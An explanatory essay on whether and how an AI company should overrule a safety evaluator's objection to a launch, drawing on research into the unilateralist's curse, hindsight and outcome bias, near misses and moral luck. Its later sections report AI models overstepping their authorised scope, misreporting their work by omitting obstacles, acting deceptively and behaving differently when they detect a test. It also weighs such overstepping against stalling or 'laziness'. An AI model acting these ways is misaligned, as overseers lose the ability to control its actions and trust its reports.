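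A rival's decision to hold back is also evidence against a release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each start a project that affects everyone. If each acts on its own estimate of the project's value, the most optimistic member will start it even when all the others rightly think it harmful, and even if every member cares only about the common good. In one version of their model, a lone decider should act on any estimate above zero, but with four possible deciders, each should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. A company about to release what three competitors have chosen to withhold should therefore suspect that its own estimate is too high.

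A record of safe launches can lower the base rate if the earlier launches resembled this one. But the evaluator probably didn't object to most of them, which already suggested that their risk was very low, so fifty safe launches that she let pass are weak evidence about one that she opposes. Ten safe launches over her objections would be more relevant, but even if each carried a 14% risk, there would be a 22% chance that all ten would be safe.

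The executive may point out that most of the people at the launch meeting disagree with the evaluator. Their disagreement is evidence against her objection only if they would be less likely to disagree when she is right. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the product managers side with their boss 80% of the time, whether or not the agent is dangerous. Their votes then add no evidence beyond the boss's opinion, even though they sometimes disagree with the boss. The philosopher David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The executive can still ask each person at the meeting what they have checked for themselves without settling that dispute.

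Who is in the room can also skew the count. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who never acquired the means because they thought it was a bad idea. A launch meeting may also leave out people who declined to work on the model or quit over it.

Finally, an executive may say that the objector cannot prove harm. If competent tests looked for the harm and failed to find it, the harm is less likely. But if she is making an evidence objection, she is disputing the quality of those tests. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of researchers who altered flu viruses in ways that could cause a disaster if the viruses escaped. When challenged, they tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong sees no reason to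 think that these methods, which suit ordinary research, could measure a small chance of catastrophe. An evaluator faces the same difficulty with a model that hides its reasoning.

### The case against ever overruling

An executive still has to decide whether any of the good grounds apply, and there is a serious argument against trusting anyone in that position to do so. The executive gains from launching, knows less about the danger than the specialist who objects, and imposes the risk on people who have no say. On this view, the executive should therefore never prefer their own judgment to the specialist's.

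Financial interest can have a large effect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have sponsored studies of their more promising drugs. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both courting investors in September. Anthropic has since listed its shares. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role* said that managers at the company that built its booster rockets had apparently weighed profits, contracts and their own positions, but not the strength of materials or designs.

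The people who bear the risk may also see the launch differently. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that any of three parties could carry out. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better, but the strangers whose files an AI agent might leak get no vote on its launch.

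### Why a general veto is the wrong remedy

If a company had to obey every objection, each reviewer would hold a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the most pessimistic member then decides, so the group blocks too many good projects, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The table applies their model to good launches, whose true value is one standard deviation of a reviewer's error above zero, and bad launches, whose true value is the same distance below zero. It assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

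| Rule for blocking a launch | Good launch blocked | Bad launch allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five can block | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of ten can block | 82% | almost never |
| Majority of five decides | 3% | 3% |

Giving each of five reviewers a veto stops nearly every bad launch, so it may be worth doing where a bad launch would be catastrophic. If every launch were subject to the veto, it would also stop more than half of the good ones in this example.

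Objectors also have incomplete information and their own incentives. An evaluator who understands the agent's fault may know nothing about the security hole in the version that customers already use. She may also expect to be blamed for missing a danger but not for causing a needless delay. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money may exaggerate how strongly its evidence supports its findings, and a safety team competing for staff and computing time could do the same. If one specialist objects to launching the new version and another objects to leaving the old one in use, the company cannot satisfy both.

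Giving an evaluator a veto might even reduce the number of warnings. Bostrom and colleagues advise a person who can block a project to consider that her veto matters only when everyone else wants to proceed, and so to require stronger evidence before using it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum discussion, disputes that the unilateralist's curse affects all agents as such. But an evaluator who waits for stronger evidence because her objection would stop the launch may keep a useful doubt to herself. If the executive only has to answer her objection, she can object earlier and with less evidence.

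Deferring to the group also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the original paper by Bostrom and colleagues, stresses that paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, though Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such successes may simply be more memorable than the failures. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. His example supports giving a lone objector a hearing, but not giving every objector control of the launch.

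In the same model, letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, works nearly as well as much more elaborate methods, but only if that member is unbiased. A chief executive who decides alone avoids the problem of multiple vetoes but still has a conflict of interest. For the gravest objections, this is a reason to give the decision to someone who does not profit from the launch. That person could still overrule the objector.

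### Objections that bind by prior commitment

A company can decide in advance that certain findings will stop a launch. It might promise not to release any agent to customers if the agent leaves its authorised scope in more than one of every 1,000 trials. If the evaluator then finds that an agent does so in one of every 200, the executive cannot dismiss the result as unimportant. The company has to fix the agent or openly change the rule before launching. The people who set the limit did not yet know which product would exceed it, so they had less reason to favour a particular launch.

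In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists restrained themselves in this way, agreeing to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Nobody had to settle how dangerous each experiment was while the moratorium lasted.

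OpenAI's handling of Astra is a less clear example. Its framework had set the Critical threshold in advance, and the company slowed the release when the model might have reached it. But by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating and called for stronger safeguards, it was already rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. According to Axios, most of the old text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

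New knowledge is a good reason to revise a rule. A revision made when a valuable model is close to exceeding the limit still deserves suspicion, because the company may be making an exception for that model. Announcing the change is not enough to justify it. The company should also explain what it has learned since it wrote the rule, and apply the new version to later launches, even when it would prefer the old one.

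Too many binding rules would bring back the problems of the veto, since a rule written in advance can be wrong for the case that arises. Armstrong argues that extra caution matters most for small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, because society has few other protections there, and he puts future AI in all three categories. The break-even rule also gives the least guidance in these cases, so a developer has the most reason to bind itself when the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. A developer does not need a binding rule for an agent that occasionally misplaces a file its owner can restore, and an executive can weigh an objection to that agent on its merits.

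## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging decisions

People usually judge an override after the launch, when they know whether it did any harm. In the version of the worked case where the harm would be 15, the probability of harm was 14% and the break-even probability was 19%, so the executive was right to overrule the evaluator. Suppose the agent then damages hundreds of customers' files, as would happen after about one in seven such decisions. A reviewer who knows about the damage can misjudge the executive in two ways.

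She may conclude that the damage was always likely, and that anyone who had read the evaluator's report carefully would have put the chance at 30%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency, once you know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Or she may accept that the chance was 14% and still think less of the decision than she would have if the files had survived. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision better or worse depending on how it turned out.

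Each bias can occur without the other. Suppose a gambler takes a bet with an 80% chance of winning on a fair roulette wheel and loses. An observer who accepts those odds but calls the bet stupid because it lost shows only outcome bias. A reviewer who raises the chance of damage from 14% to 30% in hindsight, and condemns the override because 30% is above the break-even probability, shows only hindsight bias, since her test is right and only her estimate is wrong. If the executive had written down the 14% before the launch, that record might correct her estimate, but it would not help a reviewer who already accepts the figure and still blames the executive for the damage.

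### How knowing the result changes the odds

The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving students in Israel passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four received a false ending.

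English-speaking students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In every one, students rated the outcome as more probable when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the comparisons.

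The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won thought this more relevant than students who were given no ending, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it slightly less relevant. A reviewer who knows that an agent damaged files may likewise see one line in a long test report as the obvious warning, although it didn't stand out to anyone before the launch.

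In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely on average. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the increase was 8.7 points. This task is much like a reviewer's when she asks what an executive should have foreseen. Neither instruction reduced the bias by a statistically significant amount.

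People also misremember their own forecasts. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An evaluator may therefore sincerely remember, after an accident, giving a firmer warning than she did, and the executive may remember, after a safe launch, being more confident than he was.

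A modest shift in a reviewer's estimate can reverse the verdict on an override. Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had happened multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average. If a reviewer's judgment shifted by that much, the 14% chance of harm in the worked case would look like 24%. That is above the break-even probability of 19%, so a correct decision to override would look like a mistake. Fischhoff's average comes from students reading about historical events and therapy patients, and a reviewer of an AI launch may shift by more or less. Fischhoff also found that the more unlikely an outcome had seemed, the more a report of it raised its odds, so the bias may be larger when reviewers judge rare accidents.

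Later work suggests that the size of the effect varies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which depended partly on how familiar people were with the task. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, also examined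 depressive symptoms and reported its result in almost the same words as Seda's study, so it may not be an independent test. Hindsight bias probably exists, but these results don't justify assuming that every reviewer has it as strongly as Fischhoff's students did.

### Rating a decision when the odds are fixed

Researchers can measure outcome bias separately only if they stop people from revising the odds. Baron and Hershey did this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by stating the probabilities in each case. In their best-known example, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version and kills him in the other.

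Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments, all with students.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | Ratings 0.7 higher |
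| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | Ratings 3.5 to 5 higher, depending on the kind of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | Ratings 9.9 higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | Decision ratings 2.9 higher and competence ratings 3.4 higher |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | More willing after wins than after losses |

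The gambles are the clearest test, because in a medical case participants might suspect that the physician knew something more. In one gamble, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that he had no other information. On average, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Even the outcome of the rejected option affected the ratings. When the man took the safe $200, he was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An executive who heeds an objection could be judged just as unfairly. If a rival launches a similar agent during the six-week delay and nothing goes wrong, the delay will look foolish, even if it was the right choice on the evidence available at the time.

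Baron and Hershey suggested that people pay more attention to arguments that the outcome seems to confirm. After a patient dies on the operating table, the 8% risk stands out more, even though the figure was available from the start. They found some support for this effect, but it explained only part of the bias. Some participants also seemed to treat luck as a skill, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

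The first experiment had only 20 participants, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated its heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their plan. Baron and Hershey's students had rated both versions of each case (a within-subjects design), and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues instead showed each person only one version (a between-subjects design), which is closer to real life, where a reviewer sees a launch turn out only one way.

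The bias appeared again and was larger. Physicians' decisions scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. The differences in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the results hard to compare. Aiyer and colleagues also had participants answer questions about the case, including whether the operation had succeeded, before rating the decision. That may have made the outcome more prominent and enlarged the effect.

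Participants in the two studies disagreed about whether outcomes should count. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students, and seven said outcomes should not count. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said outcomes should count, with an average above 4 in every group on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher than failed ones.

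So a reviewer who marks an executive down for bad luck may be following her own rule, that results are a fair test of a decision. Results are sometimes fair evidence. In the heart-surgery case, though, everyone knew the risk was 8%, so one patient's death gives no reason to think that the physician reasoned badly. Some participants may also have been defending their ratings, since they answered the question after giving them.

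### Professional reviewers and courts

Experience does not remove outcome bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They asked 112 anaesthetists to review the care. The share of reviewers who called it appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

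These reviewers knew the work well and were judging their own profession, as an AI company's engineers would be if they reviewed a launch. But a reviewer may reasonably suspect that a permanent injury reflects some carelessness that the written case omitted, so some of the 31-point drop could reflect a fair inference. Aiyer and colleagues cite other research finding that outcome bias is weaker in more senior doctors but stronger when doctors' professional identity is prominent.

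Courts face a similar difficulty when they decide whether someone took enough care. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. They told a second group that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was worthwhile, but 57% of the second found the city negligent. The second group also thought the flood had been more probable, so hindsight bias contributed to the verdict. The study does not show how much outcome bias added.

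A real verdict is harder to interpret. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter, holding that they had failed to warn the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) argues that the court, knowing about the earthquake, probably exaggerated what the group should have known. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists. Hindsight bias is a plausible explanation of the first verdict, but no second court judged the same advice without knowing about the earthquake. Most public arguments about AI launches also lack such a comparison.

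### Near misses

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have with different luck. Suppose the agent emails a customer's private files to a stranger, but the message bounces because of a typo in the address. The agent still did what the evaluator had warned about, and only the typo prevented harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers see them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors rated a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed.

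Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect later choices. Participants in the second experiment planned the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. The near misses made participants feel safer, but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. An executive could similarly agree that the agent still has a 14% chance of causing harm, yet worry about it less after the bounced email.

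*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports later experiments that support this finding and add an exception. The experiments covered decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Two of the three researchers also ran the 2008 study, so this is not an independent replication, but it covers a wider range of people and hazards.

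How a company describes the bounced email may therefore affect its next launch decision. In an incident report, "no customer data lost" is accurate but encourages complacency. The wording "private files sent to a stranger, delivery failed because of a typing error" describes the same event and shows that the evaluator's concern was justified.

### Undeserved praise and undeserved blame

People often discuss how these biases lead to decision-makers being blamed for bad luck, but undeserved praise for good luck is just as much of a problem. Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment shows both, because it measured people's opinions before and after they learned the result. Students first said whether they would let a classmate choose gambles for them, and how much money it would take to change their mind. They then read that the classmate had drawn cards from two decks and either won twice or lost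 twice.

After the wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate choose, and one became less willing. After the losses, 20 of 55 became less willing and five more willing. The rest did not change. In one version, the losing classmate made the better decision. He started with a deck whose mix of red and black cards nobody knew, lost, and sensibly switched to an ordinary deck. Students still preferred the winning classmate, who also switched even though his win was a reason to stay.

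Undeserved praise is probably more common than undeserved blame in judging overrides, because most warnings are false alarms. If the harm in the worked case is 50, overruling the evaluator is always a mistake, but a board that judged only by results would approve 86 of every 100 such overrides. The same board would condemn 14 of every 100 overrides if the harm is 15, even though overruling her is always right in that case.

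Hindsight bias can also make a bad override look better. If the harm is set at 50, heeding the objection would have prevented an expected harm of 4.9 for a delay that cost 2. If the launch goes well and the reviewer then doubles her estimate of the odds of a safe outcome, she will put the chance of harm at about 8%. The expected harm prevented falls to 2.7, so an override that was clearly wrong looks nearly justified. The shift may be smaller, because a safe launch was already the more likely outcome and people adjust their estimates less after outcomes they expected.

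After a safe launch, outcome bias may also lead colleagues to decide that the evaluator was too cautious, even though she was right to object. If they then take her next warning less seriously, the lucky override has made the company's later decisions worse.

### What reduces the biases

Telling people to disregard the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. It made no significant difference in Fischhoff's experiments, and an instruction meant to counter hindsight didn't work in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case. Knowing about outcome bias is not enough either. Some students in Baron and Hershey's study said that outcomes were irrelevant and that they had ignored them, but still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

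Considering how things could have turned out differently works better. Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probability they would have given it beforehand. Others did the same, but first wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Fewer of those who wrote down reasons showed hindsight bias, though the exercise did not eliminate it, despite the paper's title. A reviewer could similarly write down, after an accident, why a competent person might have expected the launch to be safe, and after a safe launch, how it could have gone wrong. This is meant to improve the reviewer's estimate of the probability, so it may do less for a reviewer who estimates it correctly but still holds the result against the executive.

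Considering the decision-maker's reasons first seems to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced the bias by drawing attention to people's intentions before asking anyone to evaluate their decisions. The result may not carry over fully to an executive who meant well but misread the evidence, because someone with good intentions can still assess risk badly.

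Joint evaluation, in which one person judges both a decision that turned out well and a matching one that turned out badly, is less dependable. Baron and Hershey's first experiment used a version of it, with the matching cases spread out among others. Students gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer, but in 44% they rated the success higher. The bias was smaller than when Aiyer and colleagues showed each person one case, which suggests that comparison helps, though the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much. Real launches also rarely come in matched pairs, so a company would have to invent the missing case, for example by giving the reviewer a second version of the file in which the agent did no damage.

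Hiding the outcome is the most reliable method, because a reviewer can't be swayed by a result she doesn't know. Scientific journals have a similar problem. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which peer reviewers received one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript, identical except for the results. The reviewers recommended the version with positive findings more often. Some journals now review a study's methods before anyone knows what it found.

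An AI company can do the same only if it finds a reviewer who has not heard what happened, which is hard after a well-known accident. The reviewer may also guess the outcome. As Baron and Hershey observe, people do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. If a company asks for a review only after something has gone wrong, the request reveals the outcome, however carefully the company edits the file. It can keep the reviewer from knowing the outcome only if it also sends her overrides that ended safely.

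## What an outcome can show about a decision

Hiding the outcome from a reviewer protects her from bias, but it also withholds evidence she may need. Suppose the agent damages hundreds of customers' files, and the company refuses to show her the evaluator's report, the test logs or the executive's reasons. She knows only that someone objected, the executive launched the agent anyway, and harm followed. She would be right to think less of the override than she did before the damage.

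### When a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision

Baron and Hershey, whose experiments established outcome bias, accept this kind of inference. They distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows (usually including the outcome), and what both know. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, the outcome is a clue to it.

Suppose half of all overrides are careful and half are careless, and that serious harm follows 2% of careful overrides and 10% of careless ones. If the reviewer learns only that harm followed, the probability that the executive was careless rises from 50% to 83% (10 ÷ 12). If she learns only that no harm followed, it falls from 50% to 48%.

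The inference fails once the reviewer has the decision-maker's information. If the file shows that the executive read the report, ran the missing tests and had good grounds for accepting a 2% risk, then the decision was careful even if damage followed. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are most useful when the people judging a decision have little other information, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive them about what he or she knew. A company that keeps its file secret therefore has little reason to complain when outsiders judge it by results.

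Psychologists have disputed how far this defence of judging by outcomes goes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when the practice is justified. According to Lipshitz's (1995) reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*, they argued that existing research had failed to show it was a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism of that research relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, a fallacy (for example, rain makes streets wet, the street is wet, so it rained). He also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias.

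A reviewer would commit that fallacy if she reasoned that careless overrides often end badly, this one ended badly, and so it was probably careless. If only 10% of overrides were careless in the example above, an accident would raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to 36%. The accident would be evidence of carelessness, but the executive would still probably have been careful. How strongly the reviewer should suspect carelessness depends on how common it is, which she can't learn from the accident alone.

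People judge by results even when the results add no information about effort. In an experiment in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), participants could observe agents' effort perfectly, but luck still affected their judgments. Letting participants avoid learning about the agent's luck did not help, because they did not avoid it, and handing the judgment to independent third parties did not remove the bias. It may therefore not help to let a reviewer choose whether to learn how an override turned out, or to hire an outsider who already knows.

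An accident can also reveal what the executive should have found out. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* argues that evaluators should consider only the information a decision-maker had or failed to obtain, and how they used it. Suppose investigators discover that the agent corrupts any file with an accented letter in its name, and that an hour of testing would have exposed the fault. The reviewer can fairly ask why nobody ran that test, but she has to consider whether it would have seemed worth an hour before the launch, given all the other tests the team could have run. Baron and Hershey note that a complaint about gathering too little information is just as true when things turn out well. She can check her criticism by asking whether she would have made it if no customer had used an accented letter.

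### How much one launch changes the odds

Even a reviewer who has the whole file can learn something from the outcome about how large the risk was. Suppose that in a new dispute the evaluator puts the risk of serious harm at 5% and the executive at 0.5%. The reviewer considers only these two figures and thinks each is equally likely to be right.

The launch has a 5% chance of causing serious harm if the evaluator is right and a 0.5% chance if the executive is. A launch without serious harm therefore multiplies the odds that the evaluator is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.955. A launch that causes serious harm multiplies those odds by 10.

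| Launches observed | Probability that the evaluator's figure is right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One clean | 49% |
| 20 clean | 28% |
| 65 clean | 5% |
| One harmful | 91% |
| 65 clean, then one harmful | 33% |

One clean launch does almost nothing to settle the dispute. The executive needs about 65 in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in their favor, and a single harmful launch offsets the evidence from about 50 clean ones. It is therefore reasonable to react more strongly to an accident than to a success when judging how large the risk was.

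A company can also ask how large the risk could be without starting from two rival figures. Suppose it has made 20 launches, all clean. If the risk were about 14% per launch, the chance of 20 clean launches would still be 5%, so 14% is called the 95% upper bound on the risk (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The company would need 59 clean launches to bring the bound below 5%, and 598 to bring it below the executive's 0.5%. Few developers will make that many launches of one kind.

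These figures hold only if the launches are independent and comparable. Twenty launches that all relied on the same monitoring program, at a time when no attacker had tried to defeat it, are closer to one test than to twenty. A new model with more freedom to act may be riskier than any of them. The company must also be able to detect harm, since a harmful launch looks safe if nobody traces a leaked file back to the agent. Both estimates could also be wrong. An accident would be even more likely if the true risk were 20%, so the 91% in the table does not mean that the evaluator's figure is accurate.

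Evidence that the risk was large doesn't show that the executive reasoned badly. The executive could have reached a wrong estimate of 0.5% through careful work on the best tests available, or a correct one by guessing. Suppose the break-even probability is 4%. Before the launch, a reviewer who gave the two figures equal weight would have put the risk at 2.75% and supported the override. After a harmful launch, her estimate for the next comparable launch rises to 4.6%, so she should now heed the same objection. The company then has good reason to change its policy, even though the first override was right given what anyone knew at the time.

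Baron and Hershey illustrate this kind of learning with a deck of cards. A player who doesn't know what cards are in a deck can learn something about the next draw from earlier ones, whereas a player who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing from them. A new kind of AI agent is more like the unknown deck.

A company can learn much faster by counting smaller events than by waiting for a disaster. Suppose the evaluator predicts that the agent will leave its authorised scope in one of every 200 tasks, and the executive predicts one in 2,000. If the logs of the first 1,000 tasks show no such event, the odds shift by a factor of about 90 in the executive's favour, which is a larger shift than 65 clean launches produced in the table. This calculation requires the tasks to be independent and varied, and the logs wouldn't show how often leaving scope leads to serious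 harm. But one launch could test both predictions, as the flight of NASA's Artemis II tested one about its heat shield.

### The missing results of heeded objections

When a company heeds an objection, it usually doesn't learn whether the warning was a false alarm. In the original worked case, the evaluator objects to 114 of 1,000 launches, and 16 of those would have caused serious harm. A company that delays and repairs all 114 sees no harm from any of them, so it can't tell from its records whether she prevented 114 accidents, none, or some number in between.

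A company that overrules some objections learns more, but its experience can mislead it. Suppose the executive is fairly good at spotting weak objections and overrules 60 of the 114. Only 3 of those 60 concern a real danger, compared with 13 of the 54 the executive heeds. Because the executive tends to overrule the weaker objections, 95% of the overruled ones are false alarms, compared with 76% of the heeded ones. An executive who applies the 95% figure to all the evaluator's objections will trust her too little.

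*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies a general form of this problem, using a government that makes a decision and an opposition that might have decided differently. Each has private information about the options, and the public wants to know which is better informed but can't see how the rejected option would have turned out. The public also wants the government to choose well now, so its test matters for present decisions as well as future ones. A board has the same two aims when it judges an executive and an evaluator. An executive judged only on accidents can get a perfect score by heeding every objection, however weak, while one judged only on missed launch dates does best by overruling them all.

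Outsiders can learn little about a launch that didn't happen, as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model, planned for October 2026, showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did.

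The decision is hard to judge because of a trade-off that Saachi Jain described, according to CBS News, between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle rarely exceeds its authority, but it leaves work unfinished. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, customers therefore lost a more persistent assistant as well as time. To judge the decision, OpenAI would have to compare the value of that persistence with the harm the model would have done by overstepping. OpenAI's tests show how the model behaved, but no customer used it, so nobody observed the benefit or the harm in ordinary use.

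The successor model does not show whether the decision was right. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

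That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much worse in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have been too strict in September or too lenient in November. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra cannot show which, because it leaves out GPT-6.1. Even if customers used GPT-6.2 Astra for a long time without harm, that would not show that the September decision was a false alarm, since GPT-6.2 is a different model with different safeguards.

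OpenAI could recover some of the missing evidence by giving GPT-6.1 Astra realistic tasks in a sealed-off copy of a customer's system and counting how often it oversteps. The results would be less informative if the model behaved better when it detected a test. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. For less dangerous products, a company can release the disputed version to a few volunteers whose files it has backed up, and learn from real use at a small fraction of the risk.

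### Moral luck

Suppose executives at two companies receive identical warnings about identical agents, reason in the same way, and launch. One agent damages hundreds of customers' files and the other damages none. A reviewer comparing the two decisions would have to rate them equally, but she might still feel that the executive whose customers lost their files deserves more blame.

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for cases in which people receive blame or praise for something partly outside their control, and he and Thomas Nagel developed the problem in a pair of essays. Nagel pointed out that most people believe blame should depend only on what a person controls, yet they blame a negligent driver who kills a child more than an equally negligent driver who meets nobody. Blaming both drivers equally would remove this conflict, but Nagel saw that the principle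 is hard to limit to outcomes, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face.

Williams argued that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and that others would think it strange if he didn't. By the same reasoning, an executive whose justified override hurts people should feel obliged to apologise and help repair the damage, but need not concede that the decision was wrong.

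Experiments suggest that people judge wrongness and blame by different standards. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a study in which Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal. The researchers varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she expected to, and whether her partner was burned. Participants judged how wrong her action was by what she wanted and expected, and hardly at all by the result, but they also considered the result when deciding how much to blame her.

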